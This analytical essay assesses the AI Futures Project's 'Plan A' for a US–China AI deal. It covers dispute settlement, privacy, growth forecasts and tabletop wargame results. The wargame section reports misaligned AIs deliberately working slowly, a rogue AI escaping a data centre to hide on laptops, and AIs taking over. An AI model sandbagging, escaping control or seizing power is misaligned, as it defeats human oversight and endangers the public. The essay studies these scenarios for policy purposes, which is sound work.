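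Two of the critics Mowshowitz quotes doubt that any terms could satisfy both countries. One thinks China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that enshrines American superiority, and the other adds that America will insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that finding acceptable terms would be difficult at best, but he is more hopeful because both countries have a lot to gain and many past agreements looked impossible before they were signed.

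The limit on robots and chips may be the hardest term to negotiate. The story caps the United States at 80 million robots and the equivalent of five billion H100 chips in 2032. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the story, finds no natural point at which the two countries would settle. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has.

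China might also sign without intending to comply. The authors give a covert project less than a 10% chance of victory in their scenario, and conclude that China wouldn't think it worth trying. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed. This motive makes China more likely to sign, but also more likely to cheat. The commenter leaves out the downside for China, whose own declared companies would also have to slow down.

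Even if the Chinese government sincerely wanted an agreement, it might be unable to prove it. Kokotajlo thinks American export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, mainly because of smuggling. If Chinese officials don't know where the smuggled chips are, they can't show them to inspectors, and the Americans will suspect a covert project. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

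### Whether Washington would rather win

The story doesn't apply the equilibrium question to the American government, so it can't show that a real president would offer these terms. One critic in Mowshowitz's collection thinks the story badly underestimates American hostility to China, since many people in Washington see foreign authoritarianism as the real existential threat.

Some specialists who favour talks reject a deal on this scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a grand bargain that broadly relaxes competition over AI "neither realistic nor desirable". It also opposes easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. It reports that at the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

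A commenter on the AI Futures Project launch post thought the Deal couldn't coexist with private ownership of the AI companies, since a government worried enough to bargain with China would also seize them. But the government could control the companies closely without owning them, as it does with the private contractors that build American missiles and submarines. The commenter's stronger point is that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, while the plan needs them to connect the two by 2028.

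Kokotajlo answers that crises change what governments will consider. The United States and the Soviet Union were close to being enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. They then coordinated constantly, even while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. He expects the Deal to work similarly, with hundreds of officials on each side in continual contact. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because neither ally could gain from a German victory, whereas either party to the Deal might hope to gain from building superintelligence first.

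### The phone call in 2031

One episode in the story shows what this contact might be like. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly. The method would be extremely valuable, but it would also greatly help any covert project. It would make regulation harder too, because regulators rely on studying a model before its release, which tells them much less if the model can pick up new abilities afterwards.

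Chinese regulators think the method is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, and the two men bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally in the story, countries ban a training practice everywhere when a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

1a3orn considers the AI Futures Project plan only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would monitor chips and how each could destroy the other's, but has no procedure for deciding which uses to allow. An agreement normally narrows what the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different results from a plain contest of power. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and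 thinks governments would want to know the steps between a complaint and mutual destruction before they signed.

The Deal's survival depends heavily on how often disputes reach the two presidents. Suppose each one that does has a 2% chance of ending the Deal. The Deal then has about an 80% chance of surviving eleven years with one such dispute a year, but only about 11% with ten a year. A procedure that settled most disputes at a lower level could help the Deal survive as much as better inspections would.

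Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He argued that even a loose deal would be better than the current situation. In the later interview, he said he hoped the arguments would develop into a more formal process, with technical experts making the judgement calls.

Kokotajlo's comparison with the status quo is a reasonable defence of the Deal once it exists. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from signing. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be exchanging a diffuse and uncertain risk from AI for a definite one, a rival's power to cripple their country's economy. The comparison doesn't address this objection, because it assumes that both leaders have already accepted the exchange.

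1a3orn doubts that a procedure could simply be added, since one that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. Arms control offers a partial solution. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials discussed suspected breaches of their arms control agreements. It had no neutral judge and couldn't impose a ruling, but it let officials argue over disputes before their leaders had to. Even a system with judges can fail. In 2019 the United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body by blocking the appointment of new members.

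The Deal could also do without a deciding vote by specifying whether a disputed method is allowed while the two sides disagree. If the method stayed suspended until both governments approved it, the Chinese company would have to stop work in 2031 while the experts talked. But either government could then block a rival's profitable discovery by calling it dangerous. If the method stayed legal until both governments banned it, neither could block a discovery this way, but the company might finish the work before the governments decided.

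The story exposed this gap but also made it look smaller. A memo could have said the two governments would "jointly prohibit unsafe methods", and few readers would have asked how. The story had to show them doing it, which gave 1a3orn a specific scene to criticise. The authors already knew they had left the rules loose, but the scene led a reader to judge that this might make the plan fail.

But the scene doesn't explain why it ends well. Xi gives up a valuable Chinese discovery, and the only stated return is that the Americans give it up too. To answer the equilibrium question, the scene would need more detail, such as what the president threatened and why Xi believed him. 1a3orn notes that the Consortium, the group of countries in the Deal, keeps making decisions the authors approve of, although nothing in its structure makes wise decisions likely. A second version of the phone call, in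 which Xi refuses, would have tested the plan better.

### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wished the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He changed his mind mostly because of feedback from various people, including Richard Ngo, a researcher who had helped critique the drafts. As Kokotajlo understands the criticism, the plan was "too DC-brained" because it accepted the Washington assumption that America can't regulate AI until China does, although much of the American public wants regulation regardless.

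He thinks the new order is more plausible and a better strategy. China is more likely to take a request seriously from a country that has already made sacrifices itself. The United States would also get some of the benefits immediately and avoid the risk that a company makes the decisive breakthrough during negotiations.

He tentatively suggests making the leading companies spend 80% of their compute on customers and 20% on research and training. He guesses that about half now goes to research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%. The square-root assumption from earlier gives a similar answer. Cutting research compute from 50% to 20% of the total leaves two-fifths of it, which would slow research by about 37%.

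Kokotajlo thinks China would catch up only a little, because much Chinese progress depends on American progress. Chinese companies copy public ideas, benefit from leaks and probably from spying, and use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The plan's timing depends on how strong this link is. With an eight-month American lead and a 37% slowdown in American progress, China would catch up in about 22 months if its own progress didn't slow at all, or in about 43 months if it slowed half as much as American progress.

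The new order of steps gives China a reason to prolong the talks, because it gains ground while American companies hold back. Kokotajlo imagines telling China that the United States wants to negotiate a matching plan within four weeks. To make that deadline believable, the president would probably have to threaten to lift the limits at home, which would be awkward after telling voters they were necessary.

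Readers found this flaw, and the authors could easily have avoided it. Alexander describes the story's rule as America making only good choices, so they could have had it regulate in 2027. The story did include a wishlist of domestic measures for that year, but the authors seem to have based the order of steps on how Washington usually acts, though their rule didn't require that.

### What governments did in late 2026

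Two months after Plan A came out, the United States and China began building a small part of what it calls for. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a September summit in Washington had produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

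The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

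Under these agreements, the governments have somewhere to take a dispute but no stated way to settle it, which is also the weakness of the phone call in 2031. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. Similarly, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how to carry out the military understanding.

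The evidence about China's motives is more encouraging for an agreement. The Straits Times reported in September 2026, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers were warning about. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that a safety framework released by Beijing warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. But Thorbecke notes that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

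Thorbecke adds that Chinese researchers and policymakers have acknowledged risks. She argues that both countries should slow the race and open direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. Such channels might work even when neither government has decided whether an incident is serious enough to report.

Kokotajlo had said in July that Chinese leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously, and this is evidence that some officials do. It doesn't show that they would let American inspectors into their data centres. Domestic rules built on Beijing's safety framework would be compatible with the independent AI industry that Friedman thinks China might prefer. Such rules would fit the revised plan better than the original, since two countries that already regulate their own companies have less to negotiate.

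In *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*, Hass (2026) argued that China's leaders were still wary of the United States shortly before the September summit, despite Trump's conciliatory gestures, which came alongside a range of competitive measures. The tighter chip limits before the Shenzhen meeting fit the same pattern.

These talks involve only two countries, as the Deal would at first. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that others would have to join, because they will also build AI and large parts of the chip supply chain are outside the United States and China. In the story, most major countries join within a year or two. He admits that the authors "sort of handwave" over how those negotiations go and how much power each country gets. Under a rule that weights countries by bargaining power, most of the newcomers would have little say in which methods to ban.

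## Privacy, state power and jobs: costs made visible by the detail

The Deal would also change what governments can do to their own citizens. They would monitor the computers that run AI, which in the story do most of the world's work by the mid-2030s. Plan A gives figures for how many chips may handle private conversations and how much money each American receives, so critics could assess what it offers in privacy and income. Few readers would object to a memo with only general promises of "strong privacy safeguards" and "a fair share of the gains".

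### What the public would see

Under total research transparency, the public can see nearly everything that a researcher at a leading AI company can see. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* separates research data centres, where companies train models, from inference data centres, which only run approved models for customers. Each research data centre keeps an internal database of code, experiments and the AIs' written reasoning, and anybody can request material from it. A second, closed database holds the models' weights (their parameters) and much of the training data. Members of the public can also buy compute in a research data centre to run their own experiments on the newest models.

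This differs from releasing the weights, which would let anyone download a finished model and run it privately. Plan A bans new advanced models whose weights are released. It argues that a criminal with the weights could train away a model's refusals with little compute, while building a model from published code would take far more. It also says that users can learn more from the training code and data than from the weights about whether a company has planted a hidden agenda.

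Krier finds it misleading to present a plan that bans open weights as the more open option. In the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one technical reader said he would rather have the weights to audit today's models, because most good methods for examining a model's inner workings need them. Larsen thought the opposite, but conceded that most of the training data would be in the closed database, where outsiders could study it only through AIs. The plan's transparency would therefore be less complete than its name suggests.

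Open research would still help outside evaluators a lot. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described on the blog Planned Obsolescence how METR assessed the risk of companies losing control of their AI. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance, so they couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the answers. With open research, they could have looked for problems they hadn't thought to ask about and discussed their findings with anyone.

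Publication has drawbacks too. The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a secure area and released only redacted reports. Companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. Larsen says total transparency is "NOT a load bearing part" of the plan, and the METR researcher expects governments will have to settle for a more limited system of outside audits.

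### Who could read the conversations

Customers' conversations come under different rules. Companies must keep records when AIs do dangerous work, such as building robots or researching engineered pandemics. Most other uses, including ordinary chat, medicine and law, can run with "zero data retention", which means the company doesn't store the conversation. But only AIs behind the frontier qualify for full zero data retention.

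In a critique of the AI Futures Project plan, 1a3orn reports worldwide limits on each level of privacy, measured in H100 chips. Dividing each limit among eight billion people gives a sense of scale.

| Level of privacy | Worldwide limit, in H100s | Chips per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private | 100 thousand | 1 for every 80,000 people |
| Partly private (protection is probabilistic) | 100 million | 1 for every 80 people |
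| Not private | 100 billion | about 12 each |

Once companies had used up all three limits, about one chip in a million would be fully private. The private share would be larger at first. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s when the Deal begins, so the partly private limit could cover half of them, but it would cover only a thousandth once monitored use reached 100 billion. Unless governments raised the limits, people would lose privacy as they came to depend more on AI.

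1a3orn objects that the taps inspectors need on data centre cables would make it technically trivial for a government to read almost anything people do with AI. If people use AI to run businesses or plan political campaigns, this would be like giving the government access to every file on their computers. The ban on open weights would also stop people from switching to a model on their own hardware.

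Nothing in the plan makes governments keep the privacy rules. If a country starts an intelligence explosion, a rival can destroy its data centres, but a country that starts reading its citizens' conversations faces no comparable penalty. The privacy rules therefore fail the equilibrium question. Another reader asked why China would agree to Plan A instead of the same plan without those rules. The story assumes good choices only by the United States, and even there a real president could drop the rules.

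Two other critics make the charge more broadly. The writer Ramez Naam, in an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz (thezvi), says he thinks the proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that the authors mean to prevent authoritarianism but calls their plan a recipe for it. Krier argues that governments, more often than companies, were responsible for the horrors of the past. He thinks the authors designed the inspections to catch countries breaking the Deal and gave far less thought to how a state might abuse the inspections.

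### The replies about power

The reply to Krier is that the American government already has most of this power. A president can use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, or block a model with export controls. Officials can already see what happens in the data centres if they want to. According to the reply, the taps would let the public and foreign governments see it too.

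Readers found weaknesses in this answer. One pointed out that using such powers uses up a president's political capital and might fail in court. Another noted that officials who want a company's records now have to give it a reason, even if they lie, and that with direct access to the hardware they would no longer have to.

The answer also conflates information about how companies train their models with people's private conversations. If the public can see how a company trains its models, the company will struggle to hide a secret loyalty in one, and rivals in other countries can catch up. This openness spreads power, but seeing the training code does not protect someone whose government reads her conversations.

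Kokotajlo's better argument is that the alternatives are worse. He asked 1a3orn whether surveillance would be milder in a race, where fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He thinks a full shutdown of AI development is the only alternative that could plausibly be less frightening in this respect. Mowshowitz similarly accuses Naam of comparing Plan A with a world where nobody restricts AI and nothing goes badly wrong.

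One reader added that few people run models on their own hardware today, so most would lose little. 1a3orn replied that private options protect even those who don't use them. If many ordinary people encrypt their messages, for instance, a government can't treat encryption as a sign of guilt, and anyone who later becomes a target can start using it. But 1a3orn expects governments to ban open weights anyway, which makes this a poor reason to prefer the present course to Plan A.

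Pressed by a hostile reader, Kokotajlo then conceded that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. A commenter warned that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics. The authors' side replied that this would probably happen eventually, but that the defences society builds in the early 2030s might be enough. So the strict limits are not essential to the plan, and the authors, who chose the numbers themselves, could loosen them. Inspectors could also read less by checking only random samples of the records, as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes.

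### Why the economy might double every year

Larsen and his co-authors intend the story's economic figures as forecasts. In the story, the economy grows by 50% in 2032. According to Rodriguez and Cox, growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments cap it at one doubling a year. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project announcement quotes a footnote in which world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

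According to Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, 60 million AI agents work around the clock at 20 times human speed in 2033. They do as many hours of work as five billion people with 40-hour weeks, more than the world's present workforce. The citizen's dividend reaches $1 million per person by 2035. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, compared with nearly half today.

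Growth is limited now because a company that buys more machines soon runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less. If robots can do all the work, including making more robots, this limit disappears. Suppose robots and factories worth $100 produce $90 of goods a year without human help. Their owners spend $70 of that on new robots and factories, and $10 worth of the old ones wear out. The stock has then grown by 60%, so next year's output will too, and the owners can do the same again.

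*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, even with today's production methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* describes how this could begin, with a group of investors building factories where robots make more robots and factories. Growth would be slower at first, and energy production might double within about four years, starting from today's economy.

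Some academic economists agree about the direction. Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to reproduce themselves would dramatically raise growth and reduce workers' share of income. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger economy. In a model by Restrepo, the workers' share eventually falls to zero, and a person earns what it would cost to do the same work with computers. A country could then have very high output and very few good jobs, so the story needs a dividend.

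### A bet with borrowed money

Krier doesn't expect 50% growth in 2032. He thinks the scenario stacks disputed assumptions "like a highly leveraged bet" and then recommends disruptive policies based on them. For growth to reach that rate, AIs that can do a task must become robots that are reliable and legal to use, companies must reorganise around them, and the robots must then replace almost all labour and build their own successors. He thinks the story moves through these stages far too quickly.

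The comparison with leverage is apt, because exponential growth magnifies small errors. An economy that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, while one that doubles every two years is only 32 times as large. A twofold error in the doubling time therefore produces a 32-fold error in the forecast of the economy's size after ten years.

Economists' estimates are far lower than the story's. Jones and Tonetti expect automation to accelerate growth over the next 75 years, but so slowly that output in 2040 is only about 4% higher than it would otherwise be. RAND compares AI that only assists people with AI that can replace them completely, and finds that the second adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, which it regards as an upper bound. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers modest, substantial and extreme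 change up to 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

Much of the gap is about diffusion, how fast people put a technology to use. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who installs AI systems for a living described a layer of "muck" between what a model can do and what a company gets from it. The muck includes legal liability, purchasing rules and unwritten knowledge. He has found that better models increase the demand for people to install them. New companies built around AI could avoid the muck and replace the old ones, but he thinks this has historically taken decades.

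Figures in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* give him some support. The share of S&P 500 companies that had adopted AI rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, but researchers found no effect on productivity. In one month, 98% of OpenAI's staff used its coding agent, compared with 17% of users at other organisations and 1% of individual users. So even a product that nearly all of its maker's staff use can take a while to spread.

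Larsen suspects that most people who cite such bottlenecks really expect weaker AI than he does. He doubts that billions of AIs could have only a small effect if they thought a hundred times as fast as people and knew far more. That is a fair point about the long run, but the story has 50% growth by 2032, several years before its AIs match top experts in practically every profession. For those years, the record of slow adoption seems a better guide, so the growth figures look too high.

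### Which advice needs the growth

Mowshowitz also thinks the scenario is too optimistic about the economy, but he agrees with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that slower growth would not change the recommendations much. That depends on why growth is slow. If AI never becomes good enough to automate AI research, there is no intelligence explosion to prevent and little reason for the Deal. If AI becomes that good but companies are slow to use it, the danger remains inside the data centres of a few developers.

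Windfall Trust describes a model by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues that bears on both possibilities. Cunningham and his colleagues find that AI does not yet contribute enough to research for progress to sustain its own acceleration, though its contribution is growing. They also find that automating AI research may have little effect on the wider economy if it improves only narrow abilities. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin while economic growth still looked ordinary.

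Assuming capable AI and slow growth, Plan A's main recommendations fare differently:

| Recommendation | Effect of slower growth |
|---|---|
| The Deal and its inspections | Still needed, because the danger comes from AI research |
| Total research transparency | Almost none |
| Long pause at expert level | Still useful, but with less money for chips, fewer AIs work on alignment |
| Mutually assured compute destruction | More believable, because countries have less to lose by using it |
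| Limits on robots | Little to limit |
| Dividend of $1 million | Far out of reach |

The dividend depends most directly on the growth forecast. Paying $1 million to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 trillion a year, about eleven times what the American economy produces now. Output would reach that level in about four years if it grew 85% a year, but would take nearly fifty years at 5%. Even then, the dividend would use up everything the country produced.

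The money is supposed to come from permits to make robots and AI chips. In the story, the United States has a limit of 80 million robots in 2032, with the total growing fourfold a year, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. If companies bought permits for 60 million new robots that year, the government would collect $12 trillion, or about $35,000 per American. But companies would pay that much only because robots were extremely profitable and in short supply. If they wanted fewer robots than the limit allowed, the permits would be worth almost nothing. Krier doubts that permits could pay for so much.

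Taxing the AI companies' profits instead would conflict with another part of the plan. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) finds that intense price competition reduces the profits that could fund a basic income, so AI has to be more capable before a government can afford one. Plan A deliberately creates this competition by publishing the leading companies' methods, and predicts that AI companies will earn much less as a result. Permits avoid this problem as long as demand for robots is strong.

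A government can promise to share the gains from AI without forecasting them. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Bores, then a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, proposed an "AI dividend" in case AI displaced workers on a large scale. Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. According to Windfall Trust, Anthropic would start with investment accounts and wage insurance, extend unemployment benefits if the rate reached about 10%, and move towards a basic income only if the rate passed its historical peak.

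Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) think policies that work in several economic futures are especially valuable. Jacobs and Imas (2026) use this as one of their tests for eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*. Plan A's dividend would meet this test more easily if it were a fixed share of permit revenue rather than a dollar amount, but voters can't tell what a share of unknown revenue will be worth to them.

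That matters because the dividend also helps maintain public support for the Deal. Mowshowitz explains that the authors rejected a full shutdown partly because they thought people would need continuing progress, and a payment of some kind, to keep supporting an agreement. If growth were slow, Americans would still have inspectors in the data centres and limits on private AI use, but they might get only a few hundred dollars a year in return. A presidential candidate in 2032 could then win votes by promising to leave the Deal.

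## Tabletop exercises: letting other people play the opponents

In a written story, the author decides whether such a candidate runs in 2032 and wins. In a tabletop exercise, somebody else plays the American president and can choose to abandon the Deal. The AI Futures Project finds its own exercise useful partly because each player follows the goals and incentives of an assigned role, so the result is roughly in equilibrium and no single writer has to work out what every actor wants.

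Individual experts also tend to predict the future of AI badly, partly because each is biased and sees only part of the problem, according to *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of the ways people picture that future. Avin considered workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, provided they are realistic and draw on data. He isn't a neutral judge, because he helped create a role-play game, Intelligence Rising.

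### A year in six or seven turns

The AI Futures Project's standard game begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story. At that point, the leading American company has just automated coding, and China has stolen the model and is running its own copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction. After that, major governments would consider extreme moves. Some later versions start in 2028, 2029 or 2030, but always a few months before AI research is fully automated.

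Eight to 14 people spend about four hours playing governments, AI companies and the AIs themselves. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, along with congressional staff and journalists. A game covers about a year in six or seven turns of about two months each. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that players should do what they think their actor would realistically do, even if another move would give them a better chance of winning.

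By late July 2026 the group had run about 100 games. About ten of them started from the premise that the United States and China already wanted something like Plan A and had informally agreed to it. The players still had to negotiate the terms, and they could back out.

### Races, warnings and late shutdowns

The standard games usually turn out like AI 2027, which drew on some of them as research. The two countries race, the American companies race each other, and the president and the companies struggle for power. Other governments are slow to recognize the danger, and the public gets very angry but achieves little. There are always cyberattacks, sometimes an invasion of Taiwan, and in a few games a world war. By the end there is usually a superintelligence, and people have put AIs in charge of more and more to beat each other. If the AIs are misaligned, they can easily take over.

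In one game, AIs at several companies warned everyone they could that they probably couldn't align the next generation. They recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster. In another game, misaligned AIs deliberately worked slowly because they didn't know how to make their successors share their goals. The person playing them had noticed that a system like Agent-4, which plans a loyal successor in AI 2027, might find alignment hard too.

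Often the leaders let the situation get out of control and cooperate to shut everything down only after a frightening incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, when it is usually too late.

In about four games, this led to the same three-way contest. A rogue AI was moving between collections of laptops while the police hunted for it. Governments had responded to its escape by shutting down most of the world's data centres, and were planning a slow, open restart much like Plan A. The United States, China or both were running a covert project on a small number of smuggled chips. The players ran out of time before anyone won. Kokotajlo thinks the outcome was uncertain, since the rogue AI was the smartest of the three but had very little compute and needed people to protect it.

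Only four of about 100 games ended this way, but nobody designed them to. They suggest that the Deal could start differently than it does in Plan A, where it follows an election and a president's decision to negotiate. Governments that signed because an AI had escaped would begin their slowdown with that AI still at large, and inspectors who track chips through data centres and sales records would have little chance of finding it on laptops.

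### Starting from a handshake

The games that began with an understanding went much better on average. One player's account of two games suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which government wants a deal. In a game similar to Plan A, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the player expected a real one to be. It led an agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other game, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't fear a takeover, and China couldn't persuade even Brazil to oppose the United States.

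Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, though the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Two games can't settle the matter, but they suggest that Plan A owes much of its success to the good American choices it stipulates, since a wise government in Beijing didn't make up for their absence.

A few Plan A games still went horribly wrong, about two of them in much the same way. The governments limited the compute available for AI development but couldn't see what companies were using it for, so they kept cutting the total. Few people could then work with the AIs, and the AIs could do little alignment research themselves. After a couple of years, the world was not much safer. Then a new administration lifted the limits, the companies built superintelligence very quickly, and misaligned AIs took over.

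These games count against blind limits, which seems to support Kokotajlo's case for total research transparency. But they don't compare transparency with ordinary auditing, which some of his co-authors thought sufficient and which would also have let governments know what the compute was for. Transparency might not have saved the agreement, because even with better-understood AIs, the new president could still have decided to race.

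The failures are also a warning for anyone who, like Davidson, would rather restrict chips than algorithms. He might avoid the players' mistake by setting the limit once instead of tightening it repeatedly. But the players kept tightening it because they lacked the information to design a better rule, and a real government without that information might do the same.

In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator after an intense struggle over the AIs and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world. Europe, other powers and many Americans tried to stop him, apparently without much success. Plan A's rules on open research and wider access are supposed to prevent this kind of takeover. Kokotajlo had forgotten the details of the game and didn't say whether the players had adopted those rules, so it's unclear whether the rules failed.

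The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have published a systematic record of its games, so the counts rest on what Kokotajlo remembered in an interview. The sample of Plan A games is also small. If three of ten failed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, even assuming the ten were a random sample of possible futures. They weren't a random sample, because the group chose the starting point and many of the players.

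We also can't use the games to estimate the chance of an AI takeover. The person playing the AIs often decides whether they are aligned, and in at least one version draws their goals from a prepared range. If the AIs are misaligned in half the games, misaligned AIs can take over in at most half, whatever real AIs would do. The games are better evidence about the human players, who keep handing power to AIs without knowing whether they are aligned.

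### Intelligence Rising and broken promises

The developers of Intelligence Rising have published much more about their results. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represented two years in the game's early form, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped develop the game.

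In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among technologies. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then works out the results of all the teams' moves together. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll decides whether it is safe, so that this doesn't depend on one player's opinion. But the facilitators still have to decide how to set up the roll.

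No team ever delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about AI safety, and the teams playing companies often spent much of the game telling everyone else how important it was. A fictional catastrophe is easier to risk than a real one, and some players may have wanted to see what happened. Still, the result resembles the AI Futures Project game in which chief executives overruled their own AIs.

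Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare, and players commonly broke them. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply. Cheating was harder the more effort players had put into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway.

Such treaties can fail even when each member is fairly trustworthy. If four parties decide independently and each has an 84% chance of complying, at least one will cheat about half the time. Plan A's Deal eventually includes most major countries. Many of them couldn't build superintelligence alone, so the number whose compliance matters is smaller, but it grows as the plan helps more countries catch up.

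The game's structure may exaggerate the cheating. Conflicts often broke out in the closing minutes, and a team that breaks a promise on the last turn can't be punished for it later. Governments normally expect to deal with each other for decades. But a government that thought superintelligence would give it permanent dominance might think it was on the last turn, so this flaw could make the game more realistic.

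Players often prevented a catastrophe by pausing before they reached human-level AI, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and signed agreements with rigorous verification. In both series of games, slowing down helps, but players seldom manage it in time unless the organisers start them off with an agreement. The two results are not fully independent, because both series recruit many people who already follow AI closely.

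The evidence about China is weaker. Players usually portrayed its government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. But most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were more comfortable playing Western actors. The exercises therefore mainly show how Western players expect China to respond to the Deal.

Three facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the study, and they acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory. They did publish the rules and these limitations, which lets readers judge how much the design shaped a result.

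### Advising one president

Nobody plays China in the "Day After" games run by RAND, an American research institute. RAND says the players act as a Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They discuss a crisis and recommend a response. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies and academics.

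*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one such exercise. Intelligence agencies tell the committee that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has built human-level AI itself and asks for government support. Players often proposed investing more, relaxing energy rules or giving companies access to sensitive government data.

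The players' advice depended largely on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to slow China or speed up American companies. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected whoever got there first to gain a lasting advantage also favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

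This format can't test whether a treaty would hold, because China never gets to respond. But it does test what the American government would choose, which Plan A stipulates. Judging by the six runs, a president might hear a case for a deal or a case for racing, depending on which advisers were in the room. The exercise opened with news of a Chinese programme, which probably favoured racing, and a crisis that began with an escaped AI might have produced different advice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of another crisis in the same committee format.

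A game in Warsaw in September 2025 came closer to scenario scrutiny, because its players were testing a strategy they already had. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how 19 leaders of the animal movement tried their usual campaigning in a world of fast AI progress and international tension. Moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts. Governments that feared unrest cracked down on protests, so mass mobilisation, one of the movement's standard tactics, worked poorly. Because the campaigners found this problem with their plan themselves, it is harder to dismiss than the same criticism from an outsider.

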